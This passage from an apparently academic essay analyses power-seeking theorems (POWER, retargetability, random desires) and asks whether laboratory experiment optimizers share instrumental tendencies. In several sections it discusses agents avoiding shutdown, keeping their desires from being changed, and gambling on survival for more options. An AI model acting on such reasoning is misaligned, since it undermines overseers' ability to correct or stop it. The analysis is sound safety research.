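$$\left|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\right| \;\leq\; (c-b)\left(1-\gamma^{k}\right)$$

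With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.01 for a reset of one step, about 0.096 for ten steps and 0.63 for a hundred. The limit for ten steps is about a tenth because the agent spends ten of its roughly one hundred steps on cleaning. If there is no reset, k is infinite and the limit is c − b, which rules out nothing.

For any fixed k, the limit goes to zero as γ approaches 1. A very patient agent therefore loses almost no POWER through damage it can repair, however long the repair takes. But the POWER of C, an absorbing state, stays at 1/2 however patient the agent is.

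A recipe can reduce POWER by more if the reset can fail. Suppose that cleaning takes one step, works with probability q, and otherwise wrecks the apparatus permanently. By the same reasoning, a recipe that makes cleaning necessary can reduce POWER by at most (c − b)(1 − γq). With q = 0.99 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.02, twice the limit for a reset that always works. As γ approaches 1, the limit approaches 1 − q, the chance of permanent failure, instead of zero. Patient agents therefore have a reason to care about small risks of irreversible damage, even though they have little reason to care about delays.

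In the dye-mixing campaigns, the robot took a fresh pipette tip in every cycle. A reset within the step takes no extra time, so if it works perfectly, all recipes leave the agent with exactly the same POWER, as in the first laboratory.

### Dreamland

Thorstad objects that if counts of reachable states predict behaviour, we should be able to control an agent by adding states. In the eight-state example, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave but where it can move from any state to any other in one step. The states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms. Entering Dreamland is then optimal for most reward functions, by the second part of Proposition 6.9.

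Dreamland is a bandit problem with a one-way entrance. Suppose it replaces C in the three-recipe laboratory and has 98 states, each with its own independent reward. Together with A and B, that makes 100 places to stay, and the best of them is in Dreamland under 98% of the reward orderings. An agent that maximizes average reward should therefore end up in Dreamland 98% of the time. But if every state in Dreamland has the same reward, the agent should end up there only a third of the time, the same as if Dreamland were a single absorbing state.

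Thorstad offers defenders of the theorems two answers. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we can remove the danger just by telling the agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but defenders who choose it must give up the style of argument that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown, because it also relied on counting states without asking how much the agent cares about the differences between them.

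The second answer seems right, and Thorstad is also right about its drawback. The theorem remains true in Dreamland, but most of the permuted goals it counts there are like caring a great deal about sheep number 41. Tarsney reads the permutations as a description of an observer's ignorance, but this raises a similar problem because the observer has to decide how finely to divide the outcomes before treating them all alike.

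The drawback is small for a laboratory optimizer, because its objective is known. The dye-mixing objective is the distance between a mixture and a target colour, so no state in Dreamland scores anything, and having 98 such states is worth no more than having one. A broken plate reader also produces no score. The known objective therefore makes Dreamland unattractive to this optimizer and, if the optimizer plans ahead, gives it a reason to keep the plate reader working.

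### The action log

Thorstad adds states to the world, whereas one critic, in an online exchange with Turner, added states only to the world's description. If a student writes down everything she does in a blog that nobody reads, and we include the blog's text in the state, then no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The diagram of the MDP becomes a tree that branches equally at every point, and POWER is the same along every branch.

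The trick also works on the laboratory with the absorbing recipe. If the state includes a log of every command the agent has sent, and the log keeps growing after C has ruined the apparatus, a campaign of four commands can end with any of 81 logs. Whichever recipe comes first, 27 of these are still reachable. If each final log has its own independent reward, which the agent receives forever after, every first command leads to a POWER of 27/28 at γ = 1. Ruining the apparatus no longer reduces POWER, although nothing about the apparatus has changed.

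The critic concluded that POWER depends on arbitrary modelling choices unless we choose the distribution over reward functions carefully. On this view, it would be absurd for instrumental convergence to stop applying to a world because of a log that influences nothing.

The first part of Turner's reply was that the modeller isn't free to choose the states, because the MDP is determined by how the environment works and how a designer encodes the agent's observations and actions. For example, we can check that a particular Pac-Man agent doesn't encode the "game over" screen as an enormous number of different states. If it did, optimal policies would tend to run straight into the ghost, since dying would offer the most choice.

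Turner also accepted that POWER is equal everywhere once the log really is part of the state, and argued that this is correct. A reward function that can depend on the log can reward any sequence of commands directly, for instance by giving 1 if the log begins with A, A, C and 0 otherwise. A working apparatus does not help to achieve most goals of this kind. The goals that people would actually give an agent do not depend on the log, so adding it does not change the optimal behaviour for those goals or remove any reason the agent had to avoid shutdown.

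Turner and the critic also disagreed about whether such logs exist. The critic suggested that a security camera would serve as one. Turner answered that a camera can film only what the robot does, so it stops recording the agent's choices once the robot is destroyed, while the log in the example magically keeps recording them. The critic then argued from physics that if the world is deterministic and reversible, a complete description of its present state usually contains enough information to work out every past action, so a sufficiently detailed model always includes a log. Turner has since accepted something close to this for agents that observe the complete state of a reversible world, but not for agents that see only part of it.

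By the end of the exchange, the two agreed on how to calculate POWER but not on which goals to count. The critic wanted to weight goals by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them, which would favour simple goals. Turner also expected real goals to be structured enough for instrumental convergence to show up in practice. Little of the dispute remains if we fix the goal, because adding a log that the goal ignores affects which other goals are counted but doesn't change the scores or the best policy.

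Whether a laboratory is a bandit problem depends on the laboratory itself, not just on how someone describes it, at least for a given set of recipes and measurements. Adding a log to a correct MDP only adds useless information, so its predictions stay correct, but leaving information out can make them wrong. If recipe A scores 0.8 before C is run and 0 afterwards, a model that gives A a constant score is wrong, and anyone can check this by running A, then C, then A again. An optimizer can still use a stateless model of a laboratory that has states.

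### Goals about whole histories

So far, rewards have been assigned to states. But an agent might care about the whole course of a campaign, such as whether its results improved steadily. Turner compares three kinds of goals using an agent that looks at a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", after which nothing it does affects what it sees.

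Suppose first that the goal assigns a value to every possible history of observations. With an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the agent can bring about 10<sup>196</sup> different histories if it begins with the second pixel, but only one if it begins with the first. So for every goal of this kind, staying alive is at least as good under at least 10<sup>196</sup> out of every 10<sup>196</sup> + 1 permuted versions. The argument also applies if choosing the first pixel limits the agent to two working pixels instead of killing it. That would leave about 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> histories, and keeping full control would still be at least as good under all but about one in 10<sup>182</sup> of the permuted goals.

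Goals about states give a much weaker result. Even with an image of 2 by 2 pixels, a living agent can produce about 10<sup>29</sup> histories. But if it maximizes its average reward and stays in its final state forever, only the final image matters. A living agent has 16 possible final images and a dead agent has one, so 16/17 of the permuted goals favour survival.

The tendency disappears completely with the third kind of goal, which depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. A dead agent can still choose which pixel to try to flip, and its goal may give a different value to each sequence of futile attempts. Both first moves allow the same number of possible histories, so every goal that favours one move has a permuted version that favours the other. Turner describes the typical optimal behaviour as "random twitching". The action log has the same effect because it lets the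 agent's goal depend on its past actions.

We can repeat the comparison in the three-recipe laboratory with a campaign of four experiments. Suppose each recipe gives a recognizable result, and running C ruins the laboratory, which then repeats C's result forever. An agent can produce 15 different sequences of results if it begins with A, 15 if it begins with B, and only one if it begins with C. The table shows how often each recipe is an optimal first move if no two outcomes have the same value.

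| What the goal is about | Any recipe can follow C | C is absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| The last result | A, B and C always | A and B always, C 1/3 |
| The whole sequence of results | A, B and C 1/3 each | A and B 15/31 each, C 1/31 |
| The commands and the results | A, B and C 1/3 each | A, B and C 1/3 each |

In the laboratory with the absorbing recipe, the strength of the tendency depends heavily on the kind of goal. The bandit laboratory shows no tendency for any of these kinds of goal, because every first recipe leaves the same number of final results, sequences or logs reachable. The first premise therefore holds for a much wider range of goals than the state-based rewards of the original theorems.

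Turner concludes that the theorems apply beyond MDPs, whenever an agent compares finite sets of lotteries over outcomes, gives each outcome a value and maximizes the expected value. The lotteries must still match under some exchange of outcomes. If one first move leads to three equally likely histories and the other to two, no exchange can turn probabilities of one third into one half, so the theorems do not apply. Noisy measurements could easily break the match, so in a real laboratory the proofs may not cover even a large difference in options.

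The theorems require that one choice leaves open copies of everything that another leaves open. States are the most familiar way to meet this condition, but they aren't necessary. An agent that makes a single choice, with no later step, can also meet it if one of its options covers more outcomes than another.

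## One-off choices and larger sets of outcomes

If the theorems can apply to a single choice, the first premise of the argument for exempting laboratory optimizers looks doubtful. Turner and Tadepalli prove a tendency of the same mathematical form for single actions, and one of their examples is an algorithm that learns to play a five-armed bandit. If that tendency is a kind of power-seeking, then power-seeking can arise in bandit problems too.

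### Retargetable decisions

Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision procedure by a parameter θ, which may be a reward function, a utility function or any other setting that affects what the procedure chooses. For a set of outcomes A, f(A | θ) is the probability that the choice falls in A. The procedure is retargetable from A to another set B if some permutation φ of the parameter reverses every preference for A:

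$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \;\Rightarrow\; f(A \mid \varphi\theta) < f(B \mid \varphi\theta)$$

A procedure that always picks the same outcome in A is not retargetable, because changing θ has no effect on it.

Suppose that Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and that his utilities for these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 respectively. He will choose death. If we swap the utilities of death and the cherry, he will choose the cherry, and if we instead swap those of death and the apple, he will choose the apple. Of the six ways to assign the three numbers, two make death the best outcome and four make a piece of fruit the best.

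The general proof counts in the same way. Suppose that n permutations each turn a preference for A into a preference for B, that they all lead to parameters the procedure could actually have, and that no two of them ever lead to the same parameter. Then each parameter that favours A comes with n others that favour B, and none of these gets counted twice. So within every orbit,

$$\left|\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\}\right| \;\geq\; n\,\left|\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') < f(A \mid \theta')\}\right|$$

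Such a procedure is n-retargetable, and it is at least as likely to choose from B as from A for at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit.

The proof doesn't require the agent to choose well. An agent that minimizes its utility also gets fruit in four of the six Pac-Man cases. The same goes for an agent that picks at random among all outcomes above some threshold, and for one that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them. Any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of its options has the tendency, provided that B contains n copies of A and the exchanges leave the whole menu of options unchanged. We therefore can't dismiss the result for laboratories just because real optimizers fall short of the optimum.

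### One action against four

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts at the top of a ladder and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. As a warm-up, Turner and Tadepalli consider only this first action, and compare going down with the set of the other four. An agent that chooses at random picks one of the four with probability 4/5. An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is 4-retargetable, because if going down has the highest reward, we can swap its reward with that of any of the other four. Five different rewards can be assigned to the actions in 120 ways. Going down is best in 24 of them, and one of the other actions is best in 96.

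Their bandit learner has to find out the rewards by trial. It has five arms, each of which pays a fixed amount, and 100 trials. In most trials it plays the arm with the best estimate so far, but with probability ε it explores by trying another arm (a rule called ε-greedy). At the end it settles on the arm with the best estimate. As the payoffs have no noise, the learner needs to try the best arm only once to recognize it. In each trial it does so with probability at least ε/4, so it settles on the best arm with probability at least

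$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{100}$$

With ε = 0.1, this is about 92%. If arm 1 is the best, we can swap its payoff with any other arm's, and the learner will then most likely settle on that other arm. The learner is therefore 4-retargetable too. For at least four fifths of every orbit, it is at least as likely to settle on one of arms 2 to 5 as on arm 1.

This is a correct theorem about a bandit problem, but the tendency it describes has nothing to do with power. If we compared jumping with the other four actions instead, the tendency would be away from jumping. Each arm is equally unlikely to beat all the others, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to prefer any particular arm. In a laboratory with 40 recipes, it predicts only that any given recipe is probably not the best one.

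The agent also has to choose a single arm, not "the larger set". Once it chooses one of the four arms in that set, the other three are no more available than if it had gone down. If there is another round, all five arms are available again whatever it chose. Likewise, in the three-recipe laboratory, the best recipe is B or C under two thirds of the orderings, but the agent has the same POWER after running any of the three.

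### A larger set with one entrance

Turner and Tadepalli then suppose that the player dies at once unless the first action is to go down. Going down is still only one of five actions, so agents that are retargetable over actions tend to avoid it. The prediction reverses if we count the places where the player can end up, because going down leads to all the rooms of the temple and the other four actions lead only to death. Going down is therefore the best choice under most reward functions over these outcomes.

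Going down is now useful for many goals. A player who wants the sword and a player who wants the torch will make different choices later, but both have to survive the first step. In a bandit problem, by contrast, agents with different goals play different arms.

Suppose a laboratory agent can stop its campaign or run one of nine recipes, and each of the ten results is equally likely to be the one it likes best. If all ten options are on a single menu, the agent picks something other than "stop" with probability 9/10. Now suppose that it must first choose between "stop" and "continue", and is offered the nine recipes only if it continues. It continues with probability 9/10, so someone who watched only how often such agents stop couldn't tell the two laboratories apart. But disabling one recipe on the single menu would matter to only one agent in ten, while disabling "continue" would matter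 to nine in ten. "Continue" is therefore the only option in either laboratory that most of these agents have a reason to protect.

The same reasoning applies to leaving the first room in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose the reward depends only on which items the player holds after 1,000 steps, with a separate value for keys, swords, torches and amulets. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. One who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. We can swap the key's value with that of any of these three items, so for at least three quarters of each orbit, leaving is at least as likely as staying.

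An actual learning algorithm has this tendency only if it can find its way out of the first room. The older algorithm DQN never does, whatever the items are worth, so no change of reward can retarget it to the rooms beyond. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which explores far better, to be much more retargetable, and they think the same will hold for more capable algorithms in general. Similarly, an optimizer that can only set dye volumes can't be retargeted to guard the plate reader, because it has no way to guard it.

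In their discussion, they list retargetability over actions, rather than final outcomes, among the cases where their results may not be worrying. They write that it "seems less concerning, but also less practically useful". The bandit learner fits the description "less concerning". Retargetability over actions is less useful for a robot that has to clean a room, since cleaning takes many steps and someone has to be able to direct the robot to the end result. This drawback applies less to a recipe optimizer, whose whole job may be to pick the right item from a list.

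### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow analyzes one-off choices by drawing a superintelligent agent's desires at random rather than by counting permutations. Gallow assumes that we know nothing about what the agent wants, and uses a number to represent how much it would like each way the world might turn out. We draw these numbers independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. In the decisions that matter most to Gallow, a description of the world includes what the agent did, so two acts never lead to the same world.

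Proposition 3 of the paper states that, for any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of random numbers whose averages cancel out, and the remainder is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds however different the acts are, so if the agent makes a single choice between running a recipe and smashing the detector, we should give the two options even odds.

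With three or more acts, a slight bias appears. Proposition 4 adds the assumption that the random numbers follow a normal distribution. The spread of an act's expected utility is then proportional to

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{W} P_A(W)^2}$$

where P<sub>A</sub>(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A. This quantity is 1 if the agent knows exactly what will happen, 0.71 if two worlds are equally likely and 0.58 if three are. An act that might lead to several worlds has an expected utility that averages over them, so it tends to be middling, and a middling act is less often the best of three. It is also less often the worst. The agent is therefore more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

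The effect is small. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. For three recipes with one, two and three equally likely results, we get similar probabilities of 37.5, 32.4 and 30.1 per cent.

A preference for predictable acts differs from a preference for power. Gallow points out that improving one's own intelligence or technology may well leave more to chance, because the results are hard to predict. In a laboratory, the bias would favour reproducible recipes over erratic ones by a few percentage points, and only while we knew nothing about the objective.

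By Proposition 5, in a decision with n acts, the agent chooses any given act with probability at least 1/2<sup>n−1</sup>, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. This is because, by Proposition 3, an act beats each alternative with probability 1/2, and an act that has beaten one alternative is more likely to beat the next. The true probability is often much higher than this limit. With five equally predictable arms, for example, the limit is about 6%, but each arm has a 20% chance of being the best.

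A given set of four such arms contains the best one with probability 4/5, as in the warm-up with one action against four. This is consistent with Proposition 3, which compares one arm with one other arm, not with a group.

### Plans and first steps

Gallow finds a stronger bias when the agent makes several choices in a row. In an example called "Take or Wait?", the agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. Suppose there are ten prizes whose values are independent random numbers from the same distribution, and the agent has to take the last one if it has refused the others.

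A "resolute" agent chooses the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. There are ten plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine of them begin with waiting. A "sophisticated" agent decides only about today, taking into account what it will want to do later. It compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. Both agents wait with probability 9/10.

The same mechanism gives the agent a reason to protect its desires. Suppose it can keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or accept new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two worlds, while changing them gives it a third. If the values of the three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better with probability 2/3. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of intermediate aims.

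A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because most plans begin with a round of roulette, an agent with random desires will probably play. Even if the game has at most two rounds, the probability that it plays is about 64% when its values are normally distributed. In a laboratory, the safe option might be to end the campaign and keep the best recipe so far, and the roulette might be to run a reaction that could destroy the instrument.

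A reader who commented on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, criticized its treatment of resolute agents. The reader first objected that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later, which a model of a single choice can't represent. Gallow replied that a resolute agent's whole series of decisions reduces to one choice among plans. Proposition 3 then applies to the plans, so given a power-seeking plan and any other plan, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow added that two biases pull in opposite directions, since more plans begin by gaining power, but these plans leave more to chance. Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger in a complicated environment.

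The reader answered that Proposition 3 compares whole plans, but the question is about their first steps. One plan might consist of a million small changes to the world, while another begins with an improvement in technology and continues with 999,999 larger changes. The agent may be equally likely to prefer either one, even if nearly all the plans that could turn out to be best begin with the improvement. Gallow's own example confirms this. In "Take or Wait?", the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, yet the best plan begins with waiting nine times out of ten. Proposition 3 is therefore not evidence that resolute agents lack common first steps.

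In the example with the improved technology, the improvement has an advantage only if similar histories have similar values. To exclude both of Gallow's biases, the reader stipulated that nothing is left to chance and that the agent has the same number of actions with or without the improvement. Every first step then leads to equally many histories. If the values of the histories are independent, as Gallow assumes, the improvement is no more likely than any other first step to begin the best plan. If similar histories have similar values, larger changes give the agent a wider range of values to choose from. The reader did propose random goals that meet this condition.

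Smooth goals are also more realistic, and the dye-mixing objective is smooth. But smoothness doesn't create such an advantage in a bandit problem. It makes neighbouring arms give similar rewards, and every arm remains available whichever one the agent plays.

### Branches of a decision tree

Tarsney's agents compare first steps, choosing between branches of a decision tree by the lotteries available from each. He assumes less about random goals than Gallow does. He assumes only that all permutations of the utilities are equally likely, that no range of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities need not be independent or spread evenly around an average.

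His two results about branches that offer more lotteries use two definitions of having more power. He adds two more definitions that allow for an exchange of outcomes. The table shows what he proves about all four for an agent that flips a coin if the branches are equally good.

| The more powerful branch offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| every lottery that the other offers, and more | more than half the time |
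| lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction | with probability 1 |
| every lottery that the other offers after some exchange of outcomes, and more | at least half the time |
| lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction after some exchange of outcomes | more than half the time |

The third definition guarantees only a probability of one half because the extra lotteries may be useless. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power. But the agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and the two preferences are equally likely.

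Under the second definition, the agent will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome for a chance to reach the more powerful branch, whatever its goals are.

If a tree has only one choice node, and each branch is an arm that leads directly to a single lottery, none of the four definitions can rank one arm above another. A single lottery can't include another lottery plus something more, and it can't extend beyond another in every direction. If both arms have certain results, swapping the results turns one arm into the other, and a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

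If one arm is noisier than the other, we may be unable to say even that much. Suppose one recipe always gives red, while a second gives green or blue with equal probability. An agent that likes two of the three colours equally and dislikes the third will prefer the certain recipe in two thirds of the permutations of its preferences, while an agent that likes only one colour will prefer the noisy recipe in two thirds of them. Gallow's Proposition 3 gives exactly one half here, because it assumes that values are spread evenly around their average. So a random agent may favour one arm in a one-off choice, but this depends on the shape of its preferences and not on anything it could do afterwards.

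Before it chooses, an agent in a bandit problem may be as powerful by Tarsney's account as it is by the measure of POWER. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and an optimizer with known, noise-free recipes can do this for every outcome among its options. An agent can have this power without anyone else losing anything. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that each could decide the toppings alone, so each has absolute power over the pizza.

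The larger set of arms becomes a source of power only if we add a second choice node, so that the agent's first choice affects how much choice remains. Suppose the agent first chooses between a branch with one recipe and a branch with four, and each recipe has a different, certain result. The second branch gives more power by Tarsney's third definition, and if the recipes' values are drawn independently from one distribution, the agent will choose it four times out of five. The first premise is therefore consistent with the result about the bandit learner, if we read it as a claim about power and not about every tendency that the theorem covers.

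The bandit learner doesn't quite make a one-off choice, because 100 trials come before its final decision. Turner and Tadepalli count only the final decision, but the trials determine what the learner knows at that point. Tarsney treats free information as a form of power, since an agent that has it can still do anything it could have done without it, and can also base its action on what it has learned.

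## Learning as a hidden state

Learning gives us a reason to doubt the second premise of the argument for exempting laboratory optimizers, which is that black-box experiment optimization has no states that differ in what they make reachable. Every experiment changes the optimizer's beliefs about the arms, and those beliefs affect how well it can choose later. We can treat the optimizer's current beliefs as a state, called the information state. A bandit problem with unknown payoffs then becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs.

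### One update

Suppose that each run of a recipe either succeeds or fails, and that each recipe has its own fixed but unknown chance of success. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe a belief about such a chance by two numbers, a and b, which are the parameters of a beta distribution. A learner that considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely starts with a = b = 1. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Given the results so far, the next run succeeds with probability a/(a + b), so the belief changes as follows:

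$$(a,b) \;\to\; \begin{cases} (a+1,\,b) & \text{with probability } \dfrac{a}{a+b} \\[2ex] (a,\,b+1) & \text{with probability } \dfrac{b}{a+b} \end{cases}$$

The learner can calculate the probability of each change in its own belief without knowing the recipe's true chance of success, and those probabilities are enough to treat the problem as an MDP.

For example, suppose recipe A has succeeded in five runs out of nine and nobody has tried recipe B. The information state is (6, 5) for A and (1, 1) for B, so the next run succeeds with probability 6/11 if it is A and 1/2 if it is B. A laboratory that wants as many successes as possible and has one run left should choose A. With two runs left, the expected numbers of successes are

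$$\text{A first: } \frac{6}{11} + \frac{6}{11}\cdot\frac{7}{12} + \frac{5}{11}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx 1.091$$

$$\text{B first: } \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{6}{11} \approx 1.106$$

If B succeeds, its state becomes (2, 1) and its next run succeeds with probability 2/3, so the learner runs it again. If B fails, the learner loses little and goes back to A. B is therefore the better first choice, even though it is more likely to fail than A. A learner in a bandit problem sometimes accepts a worse result now to be in a better position later, which an agent that already knows the payoffs never has to do.

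### The Gittins index

Calculations like this one soon become impractical, because the number of possible sequences of results grows exponentially with the number of runs. For some bandit problems, the Gittins index provides a simpler method. Suppose the learner has only one arm to play, and can stop at any time and collect a fixed sum. The arm's Gittins index is the sum at which stopping now is exactly as good as playing at least once more. Scully and Terenin prove that a policy is optimal if and only if it always plays an arm with the highest index. The proof assumes that the arms are independent, that playing one arm leaves the states of the others unchanged, and that either the discount rate is constant and below 1 or the process ends by itself.

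We can work out the index for a recipe whose unknown score is uniform between 0 and 1 and shows up exactly in a single run. Let the fixed alternative be a payment of λ at every step. The average of the larger of the score and λ is (1 + λ²)/2, so the learner is indifferent when

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1+\lambda^{2}}{2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1-\gamma}}$$

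A learner should try an untested recipe if its best known recipe scores below a threshold, which is 0.5 at γ = 0, about 0.76 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.91 at γ = 0.99. A patient learner with γ = 0.99 that already has a recipe scoring 0.9 should therefore still try an untested one, although untested recipes score only 0.5 on average, because it can always go back to the old recipe.

Expected improvement can get the order of experiments wrong even in very small problems. In an example from Scully and Terenin, restated here in laboratory terms, the best recipe so far scores 10, and testing either of two new ones costs 1. The first scores 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise 0. The second scores 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 0. After subtracting the cost, the expected improvement is 1 for the first recipe and 0.6 for the second. But the expected final value is 11.4 if the laboratory starts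 with the second recipe and 11.3 if it starts with the first. This is because the laboratory can skip the other test if the second recipe scores 18, and can still run it if the second recipe scores 0. The Gittins indices are 12 for the first recipe and 13 for the second, so they correctly put the second recipe first.

An actual campaign usually violates the theorem's conditions. The Gaussian process in the dye-mixing laboratory links similar recipes, so one experiment changes the learner's beliefs about many arms. Fixing the number of experiments also violates the conditions, because the number remaining affects the prospects of every arm, including those the learner doesn't try. The index can still be a good rule of thumb. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) turns it into an acquisition function and reports promising results, with the largest gains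 on problems with many variables or several peaks.

### A campaign with n experiments left

For a campaign of fixed length, the exact answer comes from working backwards from the last experiment. Jiang, Karrer and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees*, assume that the laboratory wants the best score it can find by the end. Let D be the record of conditions and scores so far. The value of running x with n experiments left is then

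$$v_n(x \mid D) = v_1(x \mid D) + \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_{x'} v_{n-1}\big(x' \mid D \cup \{(x,y)\}\big)\right]$$

This is a Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into an immediate part and the value of the best continuation. The immediate part, v₁, is expected improvement. The second part is an average over the results y that are possible under the surrogate model, assuming the optimizer responds optimally to each. The state is the record D, and the order of its entries doesn't matter, as Cheon, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *EARL-BO*.

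Expected improvement drops the second part, so it treats every experiment as if it were the last. It still favours uncertain recipes, but it ignores what a result would reveal about other recipes. Some one-step rules do count this information, such as the knowledge gradient, which scores an experiment by how much its result should raise the highest predicted score across all recipes. According to *Towards Regret Guarantees for One-Step Lookahead Bayesian Optimization* (2026), rules of this kind often perform very well in practice, although their theory is less developed.

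Solving the full equation is usually infeasible, because each possible result leads to a new optimization problem with possible results of its own. Lookahead methods approximate it. Rollout, a standard technique in approximate dynamic programming, simulates the next few experiments, using a simple rule such as expected improvement to make the later choices, and averages the outcomes. Jiang and colleagues instead build a tree of possible results. Their four-step version uses ten possible results for the first experiment, five for the second and three for the third, and optimizes all 211 recipes in the tree together. EARL-BO trains a neural network by reinforcement learning to choose experiments in a simulated laboratory, where the Gaussian process supplies the results.

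### What looking ahead gains

Jiang and colleagues compared these approaches on nine mathematical test functions that are hard to optimize, with 100 repetitions for each. They measured how far each method got from the best starting score to the true maximum.

| Method | Share of the distance covered | Seconds per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 0.576 | 1.2 |
| An earlier two-step method | 0.524 | 1,949 |
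| Two-step tree | 0.725 | 7.2 |
| Three-step tree | 0.747 | 39.5 |
| Four-step tree | 0.753 | 197.7 |
| Four steps, each imagined result set to its predicted value | 0.761 | 17.5 |

Nearly all the gain came from the second step. Two closely related functions account for about 70% of the two-step tree's advantage. On the other seven, the average rose only from 0.64 to 0.70, and expected improvement clearly beat the two-step tree on one of them. In the last row, a crude treatment of future results worked as well as a careful one, perhaps because it gives the computer an easier problem to solve.

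Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* They counted the experiments needed to find the best of 1,331 points on a simulated three-dimensional grid, including the random experiments at the start. With the best number of random experiments for each method, expected improvement needed 76.4 experiments on average and a two-step version needed 72.9, a saving of about 5%. They suggest that expected improvement, which looks only one step ahead, wastes early experiments on the corners of the grid, where the model is most uncertain, because it ignores the extra experiments this will require later. The test used a single function, and the optimizer's model was built on exactly the right assumptions about it, which a laboratory can't count on.

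Planning further ahead means relying more on the model. In the EARL-BO experiments, planning three or five steps ahead worked best on a function of eight variables. Planning one step ahead gave the worst final result, and planning seven did poorly for most of the campaign. The proposed explanation is "planning delusion", in which the model's errors accumulate over the imagined steps. On a problem with 19 variables, the learned policy beat its competitors when it started from 50 results but not from five.

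Most laboratories still use one-step rules. Wakabayashi and Otsuka call a Gaussian process with expected improvement the standard textbook recipe, and *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) attributes the popularity of one-step rules to how easy they are to compute. The learned policy took 840 seconds to make a single choice, while expected improvement took 0.28 seconds. In the dye-mixing laboratory, where a mixture takes about four and a half minutes, this delay would make each cycle about four times as long. It would hardly matter for an experiment that takes days, so computing time can't be the whole explanation.

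A better reason in many cases is that planning ahead would gain little. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) deals with a related problem, choosing which measurements to pay for before making a prediction. One-step choices can be close to optimal there if the measurements contribute more or less independently, or if they all cost about the same. Planning ahead helps when a measurement is valuable for what it lets the chooser do with later ones. According to the tutorial on scientific discovery, planning ahead should help most when the budget is very small.

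### Free information

A learner that runs B because of what it might find out is seeking information as a means to something else. Tarsney would count the information as power if it were free, and there is a classic result about why free information is worth having. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. (Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes earlier versions by Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson.) If k stands for what the agent might observe and a for the act it then chooses, the theorem is

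$$\sum_{k} P(k)\,\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid k] \;\geq\; \max_{a} \sum_{k} P(k)\, \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid k]$$

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each observation, and on the right it has to pick one act for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because the agent could always ignore what it saw. With three recipes whose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, choosing blindly gives 1/2 on average and choosing after seeing all the scores gives 3/4.

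Ahmed and Salow set out the conditions in *Don't Look Now*. The observation must involve no loss of any kind, including lost time and missed opportunities. Making it must not affect anything that the success of the acts depends on. The agent must also maximize expected utility and update its beliefs by the standard rule of conditional probability.

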